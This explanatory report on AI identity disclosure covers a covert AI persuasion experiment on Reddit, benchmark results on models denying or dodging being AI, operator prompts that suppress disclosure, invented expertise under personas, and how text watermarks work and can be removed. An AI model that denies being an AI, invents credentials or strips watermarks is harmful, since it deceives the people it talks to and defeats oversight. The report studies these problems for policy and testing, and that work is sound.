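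Girard and colleagues also asked which voice people would rather talk to. Listeners chose the synthetic voice in 36% of those trials, and in 49% when it came from the best-liked system. People did not always prefer the systems that sounded most human. A company may therefore lose less than it expects by making its voices sound somewhat less human, although the test did not include a deliberately robotic voice.

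### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Interrogators in a Turing test know to look for a machine, but forum readers usually don't. Willison reports in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* that a University of Zurich team used dozens of accounts to post AI-generated arguments on r/changemyview, a Reddit debate forum, from November 2024 to March 2025. The team wanted to measure whether AI could change people's minds.

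The Decoder puts the number of AI-generated comments in the Reddit experiment at 1,783. Some accounts claimed a personal history that made their arguments more convincing. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) mentions accounts posing as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Researchers reviewed the comments before posting them, so the accounts were not run by fully autonomous agents.

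The forum's moderators learned of the experiment only afterwards. Individual users may have been suspicious, but the experiment measured persuasion and gives no detection rate. Administrata's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that automated spam filters eventually shadowbanned 21 of the 34 accounts, hiding their posts from other users. But a spam filter can hide an account without establishing that an AI writes its posts, and the filters did not hide the other 13.

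The team shared a preliminary write-up that described the AI comments as highly persuasive, but never formally published the results. The moderators opposed publication because they feared it would encourage more such experiments. Reddit banned the accounts and prepared legal demands against the researchers, and the university then said the researchers had decided not to publish, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The researchers had defended breaking the forum's rules by citing the subject's importance to society. Their critics objected to the deception and lack of consent, not to errors in the data.

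### Company rules on denying being an AI

If people can't reliably spot an AI agent, they could rely on its answer when they ask if it is an AI. The two best-known sets of rules for AI models treat this answer differently.

In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the blogger thezvi quotes the rule in Anthropic's constitution that Claude must "never deny being an AI to a user who sincerely wants to know", even while playing another AI persona. A company can therefore rename Claude "Emma", but Emma must not deny being an AI to a customer who really wants to know.

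The word "sincerely" seems to leave room for role-play. Suppose a user writes a detective story with Claude and has a suspect ask Claude's detective whether he is human. The user already knows Claude is an AI, so the detective can say yes without deceiving anyone. It's harder to judge whether the question is sincere when a user who has chatted with the same character for weeks asks late one night whether anyone is really there.

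The quoted passage probably protects a restaurant host who gets a phone call from an agent. Its rule refers to "a user", which she is not in the ordinary sense, but the passage also forbids deceiving "the human" into thinking they are talking with a person.

In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) says that, by default, they should not mislead users, developers or third parties. An explicit instruction from a developer or user can override this default, but an implied one cannot. The section on lying has no separate rule about claiming to be human, but it allows small talk only where this is unlikely to make the user think the model is human.

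One example in that section concerns a bot called Fred, whose developer doesn't want users to know that it runs on GPT-4. Fred may answer that it isn't sure and is "just a bot named Fred", which hides the model but still tells users that they are talking to an AI. The example doesn't show what Fred should do if the developer tells it to claim to be a man. OpenAI adds that using its models to mislead people may break its usage policies, so OpenAI could punish the developer even if the model obeyed.

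The Model Spec's test for role-play is whether the user can reasonably expect the truth. By that test, made-up statistics for a satirical article are not lies, and the same reasoning would cover playing a fictional detective.

### How often models disclose when asked

*RealityTest* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, is the largest test of what models do when asked whether they are AI. The researchers first asked 784 people from 49 countries what they would say to find out whether they were talking to an AI. They then put the direct questions to 17 text models and 6 speech models. Each model had a role, such as a bank's customer-service agent, but no instruction about whether to disclose that it was an AI.

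| Model | Disclosed in text | Disclosed in speech |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92% | Not tested |
| GPT-5.1 | 86% | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 66% | Not tested |
| GPT-Audio | Not tested | 57% |
| Voxtral Small | 54% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23% | 13% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | Not tested |
| Mistral Large | 8% | Not tested |

Across the whole evaluation, the models claimed to be human in 35% of their answers and dodged the question in 20%. Evasive answers also counted as failures.

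Text models disclosed that they were AI 61% of the time in companion roles but only 17% of the time in dating scenarios, where the other person has more to lose from a false answer. The wording of the question mattered more than the choice of model. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered some versions of the question truthfully only about 40% of the time.

Many people would never ask directly. Only 31% of the responses that *RealityTest* collected were direct questions, even though the researchers had told participants to find out what they were talking to. Other responses were indirect, such as "Are you married?" or a request for a video call, and 37% did not probe at all. If 31% of people ask directly, about 29% of people would learn the truth from an agent that discloses 92% of the time, compared with about 2% for one that discloses 8% of the time. The real figures would be somewhat higher because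 some models also disclose in response to indirect questions.

Diep (2025), in *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, tested how models respond when asked about their expertise instead of whether they are AI. Sixteen open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, answered questions such as how they had acquired their knowledge. Almost every answer acknowledged that the model was an AI when it had no professional persona, but 36% did when it had one. The "financial advisor" disclosed in 60% of answers and the "neurosurgeon" in 24%, and some models described surgical training they never had. Nobody had asked these models whether they were AI, so they were not denying it, but a patient could easily be misled.

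### What an operator's instructions can do

An operator normally gives a model a *system prompt*, standing instructions that the person in the conversation doesn't see. Gausen and colleagues asked six text models 20 versions of the question of whether they were AI, under different system prompts. When the prompt only told them to be helpful, most models said they were AI nearly every time. When it added a simple human identity, such as a 20-year-old woman called Jane, most admitted it less than 50% of the time. When it also told them not to say they were AI, all six admitted it less than 1.5% of the time.

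*RealityTest* found the same weakness in newer models. It added the sentence "Never say you are AI" to the instructions for the three best text models and the three best speech models, and disclosure fell to between 3% and 27%. Claude Opus 4.6 disclosed that it was an AI nearly 90% of the time without a role, but less than 5% of the time with the added sentence. It may have dodged the question without breaking Anthropic's rule against denying that it is an AI, but the person asking would still not have had an answer.

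Instructions can also increase disclosure. When Diep told the "neurosurgeon" to answer honestly if asked about its true nature, disclosure rose from 23% to 67%. A general instruction to prioritise honesty raised it only to 26%. But Gausen and colleagues found that when one sentence required disclosure and another forbade it, disclosure stayed below 25%.

There is less evidence on commercial phone agents. Gausen and colleagues tested EVI, a voice product from Hume, and it disclosed that it was an AI much less often than the other models, even when its prompt only told it to be helpful. Phone-agent platforms often let customers choose the underlying language model, so the results from text tests should partly apply to calls. The agent that phoned Bouchon Racine admitted to being an AI when asked, but a single call is weak evidence about phone agents in general.

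### Why a notice outside the model is harder to remove

Gausen and colleagues still think disclosure should be part of the model's own behaviour. A business may forget to add a notice to one of its phone lines, and a fraudster will leave it out, but trained behaviour stays with the model wherever it is used. It also doesn't interrupt people who want to stay in a story.

Gausen and colleagues found that an operator can easily stop today's models from admitting they are AI. Better training might change that, and they suggest teaching models that an operator may change a model's style or expertise but not its duty to disclose. They also considered a fixed phrase, such as "AI alert", that people could use to always get a true answer, but rejected it because inexperienced people wouldn't know the phrase and attackers would know exactly which response to train away.

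Even a model that discloses it is an AI when instructed not to can stop doing so after further training. Diep cites experiments in which training a model on insecure computer code changed its behaviour on unrelated tasks, so a company that trains a model on its own sales calls might weaken disclosure by accident. With an open-weight model, an operator can weaken it deliberately on a private copy, and the original developer cannot see or reverse the change.

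A notice outside the model avoids some of these problems. If the provider's phone system plays "This call is from an AI" before the model speaks, the customer can't remove the notice by editing the system prompt, and it doesn't depend on how anyone words a question. But the notice is secure only if the provider controls the phone system. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own equipment can leave out the notice as easily as they can train the model not to admit that it is an AI.

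For an ordinary business that rents an agent, a notice at the start of the call is therefore the stronger safeguard. The agent's habit of admitting it is an AI when asked is a useful backup for anyone who joins late. A system prompt that contains the instruction "Never say you are AI" can also be evidence against whoever wrote it, if an investigator can obtain it.

### How to test a duty to answer truthfully

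The European Commission expects agents to answer honestly when someone asks what they are, but a provider needs some way to show that its agent does so, and a general score for following company rules is not enough. Guo and Wolfe (2026) report in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* that OpenAI's models complied with the Model Spec on 72% to 89% of test prompts. The test has 596 prompts for 225 topics, fewer than three per topic on average, and uses only text and simple situations. A model could also comply with the Model Spec by obeying a developer's instruction to conceal something.

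A convincing test would use the deployed product, with its real system prompt and voice, over a real phone line, and ask it questions that people wrote or spoke. *RealityTest* found that human questions were much more varied than machine-written ones, and it has 573 typed and 396 spoken direct questions in five languages. A regulator should also keep some new questions secret, because a provider could train its agent on the published ones.

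The tester should ask the agent whether it is an AI at different points in the conversation, because some models disclosed this much more often after 20 turns than at the start and others much less, depending on the subject. The test should count evasions as failures. It should also include a customer's attempt to suppress disclosure, since a provider can't promise truthful answers if any customer can switch them off. Some of the conversations should be openly fictional, so that a provider can't pass by making every character in a story announce that it is an AI.

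The number of questions matters too. If an agent gives *n* true answers in a row, the tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below *p* when

*n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)*

To show with 95% confidence that an agent denies being an AI less than 1% of the time, a tester needs 299 truthful answers in a row. Showing a rate below 0.1% takes 2,995. The questions need to vary, because an agent may answer one wording truthfully every time and fail on another. The tester also needs a separate varied sample for each setting that matters, such as sales calls in French.

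A regulator would also have to decide how high a failure rate to allow. If people ask a popular phone agent 50,000 times a year whether it is human, a 1% failure rate means that 500 times they don't get a true answer.

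## Whether watermarks can mark what an agent writes and says

A provider can watermark an agent's words or voice by embedding a pattern that software can look for later. This check doesn't rely on asking the agent what it is, so it can be run even if the operator has told the agent never to admit that it is an AI. A long essay has plenty of room for such a pattern, but agents often write short messages with little choice of wording, and some of what they do involves no words at all.

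### How a green-list watermark works

A language model writes one *token* at a time, usually a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability and then draws one at random. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, hide a signal in those draws:

1. Before each draw, software feeds the previous token and a key into a formula that produces a random-looking number.
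2. That number determines how the software splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The split changes from one token to the next.
3. The software raises the score of every green token by a fixed bonus, and the model makes its draw.
4. Later, a detector with the key rebuilds the lists and counts the green tokens. It doesn't need the model or the prompt.

The bonus matters mainly when no single word is far more likely than the others. Suppose the model is equally likely to call the weather "overcast" or "grey", and only "grey" is green. With a bonus of 2, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues used in one experiment, the model picks "grey" 88% of the time. If a red word has a 99% probability before the bonus, the model will still pick it at least 93% of the time.

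Someone who writes without the key will use green tokens only about as often as chance predicts. The detector measures how far a text exceeds that level:

*z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))*

Here *g* is the number of green tokens in the text, *T* is the total number of tokens, and *γ* is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. An unmarked text should contain about *γT* green tokens. The bottom of the fraction is the standard deviation, the typical size of chance variation around *γT*, so *z* is how many standard deviations *g* is above *γT*.

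Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest a threshold of 4, which about 3 in 100,000 unmarked texts would exceed by chance. The table applies the formula to invented texts, with half the vocabulary on the green list (*γ* = 0.5).

| Text | Tokens | Green tokens | z | Detected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A restaurant review, as the agent wrote it | 200 | 140 | 5.7 | Yes |
| The same review after rewording | 200 | 112 | 1.7 | No |
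| A short booking message | 20 | 14 | 1.8 | No |

Replacing about 45% of the tokens at random would be enough to produce the result in the second row, because each new token also changes the lists for the next token. The detector could catch the reworded review with a threshold just below 1.7, but it would then flag about 45,000 of every million human-written reviews instead of about 30.

### Short and predictable messages

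In both the original review and the booking message, 70% of the tokens are green, but the message is too short for the detector to rule out chance. At 70%, a text needs just over 100 tokens to pass the threshold. A 20-token message would need 19 green tokens to pass.

A platform could pool messages from the same account. Six messages like the one in the table contain 84 green tokens out of 120, which gives a *z* of 4.4. Pooling works only if the wording varies. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting a repeated phrase once, because otherwise a person who often repeats a phrase that happens to be green could look like a machine. So if an agent opens every message with "I'd like to book a table for", those words add evidence only the first time.

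Predictable wording weakens the signal even in longer texts. Kirchenbauer and colleagues prove a lower bound on the number of green tokens to expect. With half of the vocabulary green and a bonus of 2, it comes to

*expected green tokens ≥ 0.88 × S × T*

where *S*, which they call spike entropy, measures how open the model's choices are. It runs from about 0.57, when only one token is possible at each step, to almost 1, when every token is equally likely. The news-style texts in their experiment averaged 0.807, so a 200-token text should contain at least 142 green tokens. The actual average was 159.5. At the bottom of the scale, the bound falls to 100 green tokens out of 200, the same as in unmarked text.

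The detector found 98.4% of the 500 or so texts in that experiment. When the researchers left out the most predictable quarter of the texts, it found all the rest. The texts it missed were typically passages the model had memorised from human writing.

These results are encouraging for the review but not for the booking message. The agent can't vary the customer's name, the date, the time or the number of guests, and can choose only a few words around them. An agent that fills in a form may have no choice of wording at all.

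A provider could instead keep a log of what its agents write and check a suspicious message against it. *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (2026), a study for the European Commission, lists logging alongside watermarks, structural marks, metadata and detectors that need no mark. A log can contain even a 20-token message, but many people may have written the same 20 tokens, so a match wouldn't prove that the agent wrote it. Logging also requires the provider to store what its customers' agents write.

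### SynthID-Text and the cost in quality

The green-list method changes the model's probabilities, so a stronger signal can make the writing worse. Suppose every token were a choice between two equally likely words, one green and one red. With a bonus of 0.7, the model would pick the green word two-thirds of the time, and the text would need 144 tokens to reach a *z* of 4 on average. A bonus of 2 would cut this to about 28 tokens. Banning red words would cut it to 16, but the model would then be unable to write "Obama" after "Barack" if "Obama" were red.

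SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, avoids most of this trade-off. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that Claude uses a version of it, and that this family of methods goes back to a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. These methods change only the source of the randomness used to choose each word.

In a simplified version, the key and the preceding few words give each candidate word a random-looking number between 0 and 1. If "overcast" and "grey" are equally likely, the model picks the one with the higher number. Over many sentences, the model still picks each word half the time. But the numbers for the words it picks average about 0.67, while those for a human writer's words average 0.5. A detector with the key can measure this difference. It would need about 48 such choices to reach a *z* of 4, and real text would have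 to be longer because often only one word is likely.

According to Anthropic, Google DeepMind tested whether the watermark affects quality by applying it to part of the live traffic of its Gemini assistant. Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings showed no statistically significant difference between marked and unmarked answers. In a separate controlled study, people who compared marked and unmarked answers side by side also saw no difference in quality. Anthropic has an interest in these results because it needs its customers to accept the watermark, but ratings from ordinary users are good evidence that readers don't notice a decline. They are weaker evidence about rare errors that a user would not spot.

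*The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the EU's marking code, said marking reduces quality only in very short texts. If she is right, loss of quality is a weak objection to marking long reviews and reports. Marking a short booking message would reduce its quality more, and the mark would still reveal little.

Watermarks are now common. Google uses SynthID on most of its AI-generated text, images, audio and video, according to the Australian Computer Society. Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Adding Text Watermarking In ChatGPT and Codex* (2026) reports that OpenAI introduced its own text watermark, textGrain, in October 2026, and that the company says it "matched or exceeded" other approaches such as SynthID.

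Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says that supported models carry the mark everywhere, including when developers build their own products on Claude or reach it through another company's cloud. *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that OpenAI marks text for eligible EU users of ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex, but that developers who build on its models have to opt in. A booking agent that a small firm builds on an OpenAI model may therefore write unmarked text unless the firm turns the watermark on.

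### Editing, removal and false attribution

A watermark in a long text can survive a fair amount of editing. Kirchenbauer and colleagues consider a 1,000-token text written under their strictest rule, which bans red words. Even if someone who knows the rule changes 200 tokens in the most damaging way, the detection score *z* is still about 6.3. They estimate that removing the watermark from a long text requires changing at least a quarter of its tokens.

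Companies that use watermarks make more modest claims about how well they survive editing. Anthropic expects light editing to leave some of the mark in place and a complete rewrite to remove it. *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* (Southern, 2026) reports that editing weakened OpenAI's textGrain watermark in the company's own tests. Jonas Geiping, one of the inventors of the green-list method, told Search Engine Journal that some paraphrases remove a watermark and others don't, and that light rewording is not enough to remove one from a long document.

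CREATe, a copyright research centre, reports that soon after Anthropic announced its watermark, the developer Guillaume Meyer released a tool that he says can remove it. His claim alone doesn't show how often the tool works or how much it damages the text.

Better engineering cannot solve the whole problem. The watermark is a pattern in the choices between wordings that are about equally good, so an equally good version of the text written without the key need not contain it. To remove the watermark this way, someone must be able to produce such a version and tell that it is as good, which is easy for a restaurant review and much harder for a long technical report. But anyone who already has a capable model without a watermark can use it from the start.

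A genuine watermark can also mislead. Suppose someone takes the 200-token review from the table and changes "clean" to "filthy". In the worst case, *z* falls from 5.7 to 5.4, and the detector still links the text to the agent's provider. Because the watermark survives small edits, it can't show that the agent wrote the damaging word. If a key leaked, a forger could write new text that passed as the provider's.

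Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that a press release written by a person could carry Claude's watermark even if Claude had only proofread it. Anthropic has responded to such worries by saying that light proofreading leaves very little for the watermark to attach to.

The green-list formula suggests that detection depends on how much of a text an AI has edited. Suppose a student writes 1,000 tokens and an AI replaces 100 of them, of which 70 are green. The essay has about 520 green tokens and a *z* of 1.3, far below the threshold. If the AI translates the entire essay, about 700 tokens are green and *z* is 12.6, although the ideas are still the student's. Anthropic says its detector cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. A university that treats a detected mark as proof of cheating would therefore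 punish some students for using AI to translate their own essays.

A detected watermark doesn't identify who the agent is acting for either. Claude's watermark contains no information about the user, the organisation or the conversation. If an agent posts a false review of a restaurant, the owner could at best learn which company's model probably helped write it.

### Marks in an agent's voice

A phone agent can carry a watermark in its voice as well as in its choice of words. OpenAI's supported tools have added a SynthID watermark to the speech they generate since 31 July 2026, according to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), and anyone can check a supported audio file with the company's public tool. Claude's marks cover text and image files but not sound, because Claude does not natively produce audio, as the United Nations University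 (UNU) points out. If a company uses another firm's software to read Claude's words aloud, it would need that firm to watermark the voice.

A restaurant host can't use any of this while she is on the phone. She would have to record the call, upload the recording and wait for the result, and by then she would have taken the booking. A phone company could run the check during the call and display a warning, but it would need access to suitable detectors and would have to analyse its customers' conversations.

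The watermark must also survive the phone network's compression of speech, as well as re-recording if the host captures the call by holding another device to the speaker. A test on clean studio files would provide little evidence about either case. A spoken notice at the start of the call is much more useful to the host than a watermark, which mainly helps someone who examines a recording afterwards.

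### What the EU's Code of Practice asks for

In June 2026 the European Commission published a voluntary code on how providers can meet their duty to mark AI output. In the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026) generally ask for two layers, digitally signed metadata and a watermark. The metadata is a note attached to a file that reveals any tampering. It can carry more information than the watermark but is easy to lose, for instance when someone takes a screenshot, while the watermark is meant to remain.

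| What the agent produces | Signed metadata | Watermark |
|---|---|---|
| A sound file, image or video | Required | Required |
| A PDF or Word document | Required | Required, unless the text is very short |
| Plain text of more than 200 tokens | Not possible | Required |
| A very short plain-text message | Not possible | Not required |

The law firm Freshfields, in *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), interprets "very short" as under 200 tokens, roughly 150 words. Many of an agent's emails and nearly all of its booking messages would be shorter than that. Logging is optional under the code, and a provider can't rely on it alone.

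Signatories must also offer a free detector, although smaller providers may charge for heavy use. The public must generally have access to the detector if they may see the output. But Bontcheva and colleagues let providers restrict plain-text detectors to verified experts, such as regulators, journalists, researchers and civil society groups, because the results are less reliable and could mislead people.

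Anthropic has taken that option. Its text detector is in private preview for these groups and for selected companies that need to check their own Claude output. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* likewise says that access will start with researchers, and calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations. So a restaurant owner who suspects that an AI wrote a review usually can't check it herself. Restricting access protects people from false accusations by amateurs, but it leaves readers dependent on platforms and experts.

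By 2 February 2027, signatories must make their watermark detectors work together, for example through a shared service or a public signal that shows which detector to use. People would then not have to try every company's tool. It could also make platforms less likely to wrongly flag human writing. If a platform ran 50 separate detectors on every review, and each wrongly flagged 3 in 100,000 human texts, together they would wrongly flag about 150 in 100,000.

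Under the code, signatories should test their marks against ordinary changes, such as compression, paraphrasing and re-recording, and against deliberate removal and copying. The code sets no maximum error rate. Until common benchmarks exist, companies can use their own tests, which makes their results hard to compare.

By 18 November 2026, 266 organisations had signed, and 103 of them had signed the section for providers, according to the European Commission. They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Alibaba, Amazon, DeepSeek, Moonshot and xAI are not on the list. Companies that don't sign must still obey the AI Act. They have to show compliance in another way and may receive more requests for information, according to the law firm Reed Smith.

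### Open-weight models and clicks

Text watermarks of this kind are added as the model generates text. A company that runs its own model controls that step, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the watermark. A developer could try to train the model to produce the watermarked pattern, but an operator might remove it with further training.

Under the Code of Practice, developers of open-weight models should tell users in the documentation not to remove metadata marks, but they don't have to restrict the licence. Someone who builds a public agent on such a model may still have a legal duty to mark its text. They can meet that duty by using an existing watermark, though fraudsters will ignore the requirement.

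Clicks and payments are also hard to mark, because they give an agent little room to hide a pattern. An agent that has to press "Pay" has one correct action, just as it has one correct answer to "2 + 2". In principle, it could leave a pattern in choices that don't matter, such as which of two identical offers it opens first, but a short purchase contains few of these. EU law does not require marks on such actions, and a signature on the web request would be a better way to show that an agent took them.

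### How to tell whether marking works

A fair test of ordinary use would start with text that deployed agents had written for customers. Testers would let people copy it, shorten it or correct a few words, as they normally do. They would then mix it with human writing, including work by second-language writers, and run the detector without knowing which was which. They should report results separately for each text length, because a good average could hide near-total failure on short messages.

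A reasonable target might be to detect 90% of lightly edited texts longer than 200 tokens while wrongly flagging fewer than 1 in 10,000 human texts. To show with 95% confidence that a detector's false-flag rate is that low, testers would have to run it on about 30,000 human texts without it wrongly flagging any. For voice agents, testers would need recordings of real calls on several phone networks.

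Even a detector that met this target could miss most AI text. Suppose agents post 1,000 reviews on a website. Models with watermarks write 800 of them, and half of those are longer than 200 tokens. A detector that catches 90% of the 400 longer reviews finds 360 and misses the other 640, even though nobody has tried to evade detection. A regulator therefore needs to know how much of the text on a platform carries a watermark, as well as how well the detector finds it.

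Skilled people with time and money need to test separately whether they can remove or forge the watermark. If they succeed, the watermark can still help a platform label honest agents' reviews, but the platform should not treat an unmarked review as human.

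## What people do when told they are dealing with an AI

A notice that an agent is an AI harms the agent's operator if people hang up, buy less or cooperate less after hearing it. How it protects people depends on its aim, which might be to tell them something they didn't know, make them harder to persuade, or keep them from growing attached to a machine. It can do the first without the other two.

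### The 2019 experiments

In *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), Luo, Tong and colleagues randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive a highly structured sales call from either a chatbot or a human worker. Chatbots that did not disclose that they were bots sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When the chatbot disclosed this before the conversation, purchases fell by more than 79.7%.

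Customers who knew they were talking to a bot were curt with it and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic. Hang-ups don't explain the result. Disclosure had a smaller negative effect on customers who had used AI before, and when it came later in the call. But late disclosure isn't much of a solution, because the customer spends the first part of the call thinking the bot is a person. EU law now requires disclosure by the first interaction.

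*Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment using the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round of this game, two players separately choose whether to cooperate. Both do better if they both cooperate than if neither does, but each can gain more in that round by betraying the other. Of the 698 participants, 348 played at least 50 rounds with a bot and 350 played with another person. The researchers told about half of each group the truth about their partner and lied to the rest.

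Overall, people cooperated 46% of the time with bots and 41% of the time with humans. The bot's algorithm rewarded cooperation, forgave occasional lapses and punished prolonged betrayal. But people cooperated about ten percentage points less when they believed their partner was a bot, which eliminated the bot's advantage. The gap was clear by the second round and lasted for all 50. Telling another 190 players that people do better if they treat the bot as if it were human made no difference.

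The bot's learning, as well as human bias, may explain why the gap lasted. The bot learned to expect less from players who knew what it was, so it did less to bring about mutual cooperation. Players also cooperated less with people the researchers had passed off as bots. A person mistaken for a machine may therefore get worse treatment even if nobody blocks him or hangs up.

### Whether the penalty has lasted

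In *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, Xu, Dai and Yan (2025) randomly assigned 11,000 drivers on a truck-sharing platform to different versions of a voice chatbot's call about jobs. Disclosing at the start that the caller was a chatbot reduced the probability of a response by about 11%. Adding interjections and filler words, like Duplex's "um"s, raised that probability by more than 5.6% and made drivers over 10.1% more likely to show interest in accepting an order. The added words still helped when the chatbot disclosed what it was.

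That last result matters to people who want agents to seem artificial, since it suggests that a humanlike manner keeps some of its influence even after people are told they are dealing with an AI. It is weaker evidence about whether attitudes have changed since 2019. The experiment is older than its publication date suggests, because the platform had already adopted the new voice by December 2022.

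*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports a newer trial of an AI sales agent, run by the company that makes it. On 20 websites with staffed live chat, the agent introduced itself as "an AI shopping assistant". Of the visitors who chatted with the agent, 11.26% went on to buy, book or become a sales lead, compared with 11.20% of those who chatted with the site's human staff. An agent that discloses it is an AI can evidently sell about as well as people in some settings. But every conversation with the agent carried the notice, so the trial can't show how the notice affected sales. Visitors who dislike AI could also ignore the chat box and so drop out of the comparison, whereas people who answer a sales call have less chance to avoid the bot.

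People still lose trust in others who disclose that they used AI. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes 13 experiments, with more than 3,000 participants, in which this happened even among people who already suspected AI use. Trust seems to have fallen because people saw using AI as less legitimate. *LLM or Human?* (2026) reports that it fell less among people with a positive view of AI. These experiments concern people and organisations that disclose using AI, so they don't measure how a restaurant host would treat an AI agent.

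Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that AI callers were substantially less effective than human callers at getting people to repay overdue consumer loans. A year later, borrowers whom an AI had called first had still repaid less than borrowers whom only humans had called, by 1% of the original late payment. Choi and colleagues suspect that a promise made to an AI feels less binding. If so, a restaurant host who promises an AI agent a window table may be more willing to give it away. The summary of their results does not separate the effect of knowing that the caller is an AI from the effect of the AI's performance.

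The 80% figure from 2019 is a poor estimate of how much disclosure reduces an agent's success today, because the effect was smaller even then for people familiar with AI, and far more people have used AI since. But the newer studies involve different tasks, and none of them repeats the 2019 sales calls with today's customers and AI voices.

### What a lost sale means

The 2019 sales calls look like evidence of prejudice against bots. The bot sold as well as a proficient worker when customers weren't told it was a bot, so those who refused it after being told were apparently turning down equally competent service.

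But customers may refuse to deal with a bot for reasons unrelated to its competence. Some want to talk to someone who can be embarrassed by a broken promise, and some object to a company using their evening to save on wages. They are entitled to refuse for those reasons, but they can't if the company doesn't tell them the caller is a bot. A sale also doesn't prove that the customer benefited. According to Tannenbaum, the calls were about renewing loans, and some of the people who declined may have been better off without one. The fall in purchases measures the company's loss, but it is weak evidence that customers were worse off.

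The cooperation game is better evidence that distrust can hurt the people who feel it. Players who cooperated more with the bot tended to earn more, so a player who held back because the partner was a machine probably earned less. That is a drawback of disclosure, even if the player had every right to hold back.

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues suggest that people might accept undisclosed bots in return for better results, just as orchestras let musicians audition behind a screen. But they note that a bot can't ask your permission to pass as human, because asking would reveal that it is a bot. People would have to agree in advance to a general policy. A restaurant could do this by telling a booking service that its agents may skip the announcement. But a host who has never heard of the service hasn't agreed to anything, whereas the jury at a blind audition knows that the screen is there.

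### Labels and persuasion

A notice that made people harder to manipulate would justify a good deal of lost business. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, tested whether a label makes people harder to persuade. Each of 1,601 Americans read a message by OpenAI's GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some readers that an expert AI had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and didn't tell the rest who wrote it.

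The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Compared with no label, the AI label changed this effect by 0.11 points. The data are consistent with anything from a 1.7-point reduction in the effect to a 2-point increase, which rules out a large protective effect but not a small one. Older readers were a partial exception, responding less favorably to messages labeled as AI-written than to those labeled as human-written.

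Readers who saw the AI label knew more about where the message came from, but it persuaded them about as much as it did readers who saw no label. Without the label, 31% of readers thought an AI had written the message, 39% thought a person had, and the rest were unsure. Of those who saw the label, 94.6% believed it.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports a similar test with live conversations, run in the last week of July 2026, just before the EU's duty to inform took effect. In the test, 1,500 British adults chatted with a bot that argued for one of 60 policies. One group saw no notice. Another saw a card and a banner with the EU's label for AI-generated content. A third saw the same label and the bot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for and an order to conceal its aim.

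Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points among people who saw no notice and by 13.1 points among those who saw an AI label, but by only 6.3 points among those who saw both the label and the bot's instructions. This last group also argued back more, rated the bot as colder and more manipulative, and favoured heavier penalties for the campaign behind it.

The AI label had little chance to work in this experiment because 98–99% of people in every group knew they were talking to a chatbot. A label might have more effect when an agent passes for human. The result for disclosing the chatbot's instructions is more useful to lawmakers. "I'm an AI, and my instructions are to sell you the most expensive plan" gives a customer more to act on than "I'm an AI" alone. The customer would still depend on the company to describe the chatbot's instructions truthfully, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want such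 disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

Both experiments used messages that relied on facts and evidence. An argument for paying student athletes is equally good whoever wrote it, but "As a trauma counsellor, I can tell you" loses its force once the reader knows that no counsellor exists. Accounts in the Zurich experiment on Reddit made claims of that kind. Gallegos and colleagues expect a label to matter more when an AI writes in a personal, human-sounding way, so their result shouldn't be applied to bots with invented personal histories.

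### Trusting an AI less and following it anyway

People can trust an AI less and still be just as influenced by it. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, asked 2,610 people to discuss a real quarrel from their lives with a chatbot instructed to take their side. A banner reading "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable effect. A stronger banner warned that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong. People who saw it trusted the chatbot slightly less, but they remained about as sure that they were right and were no more willing to make up.

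One explanation is that a warning changes what people think of the chatbot, while flattery works by making them feel understood. Neither of the stronger banners in the experiment reduced that feeling. In a related result, *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) found that an interface exposing an AI's manipulative tactics reduced people's trust in the AI's good intentions much more than it reduced their stated intention to rely on its advice.

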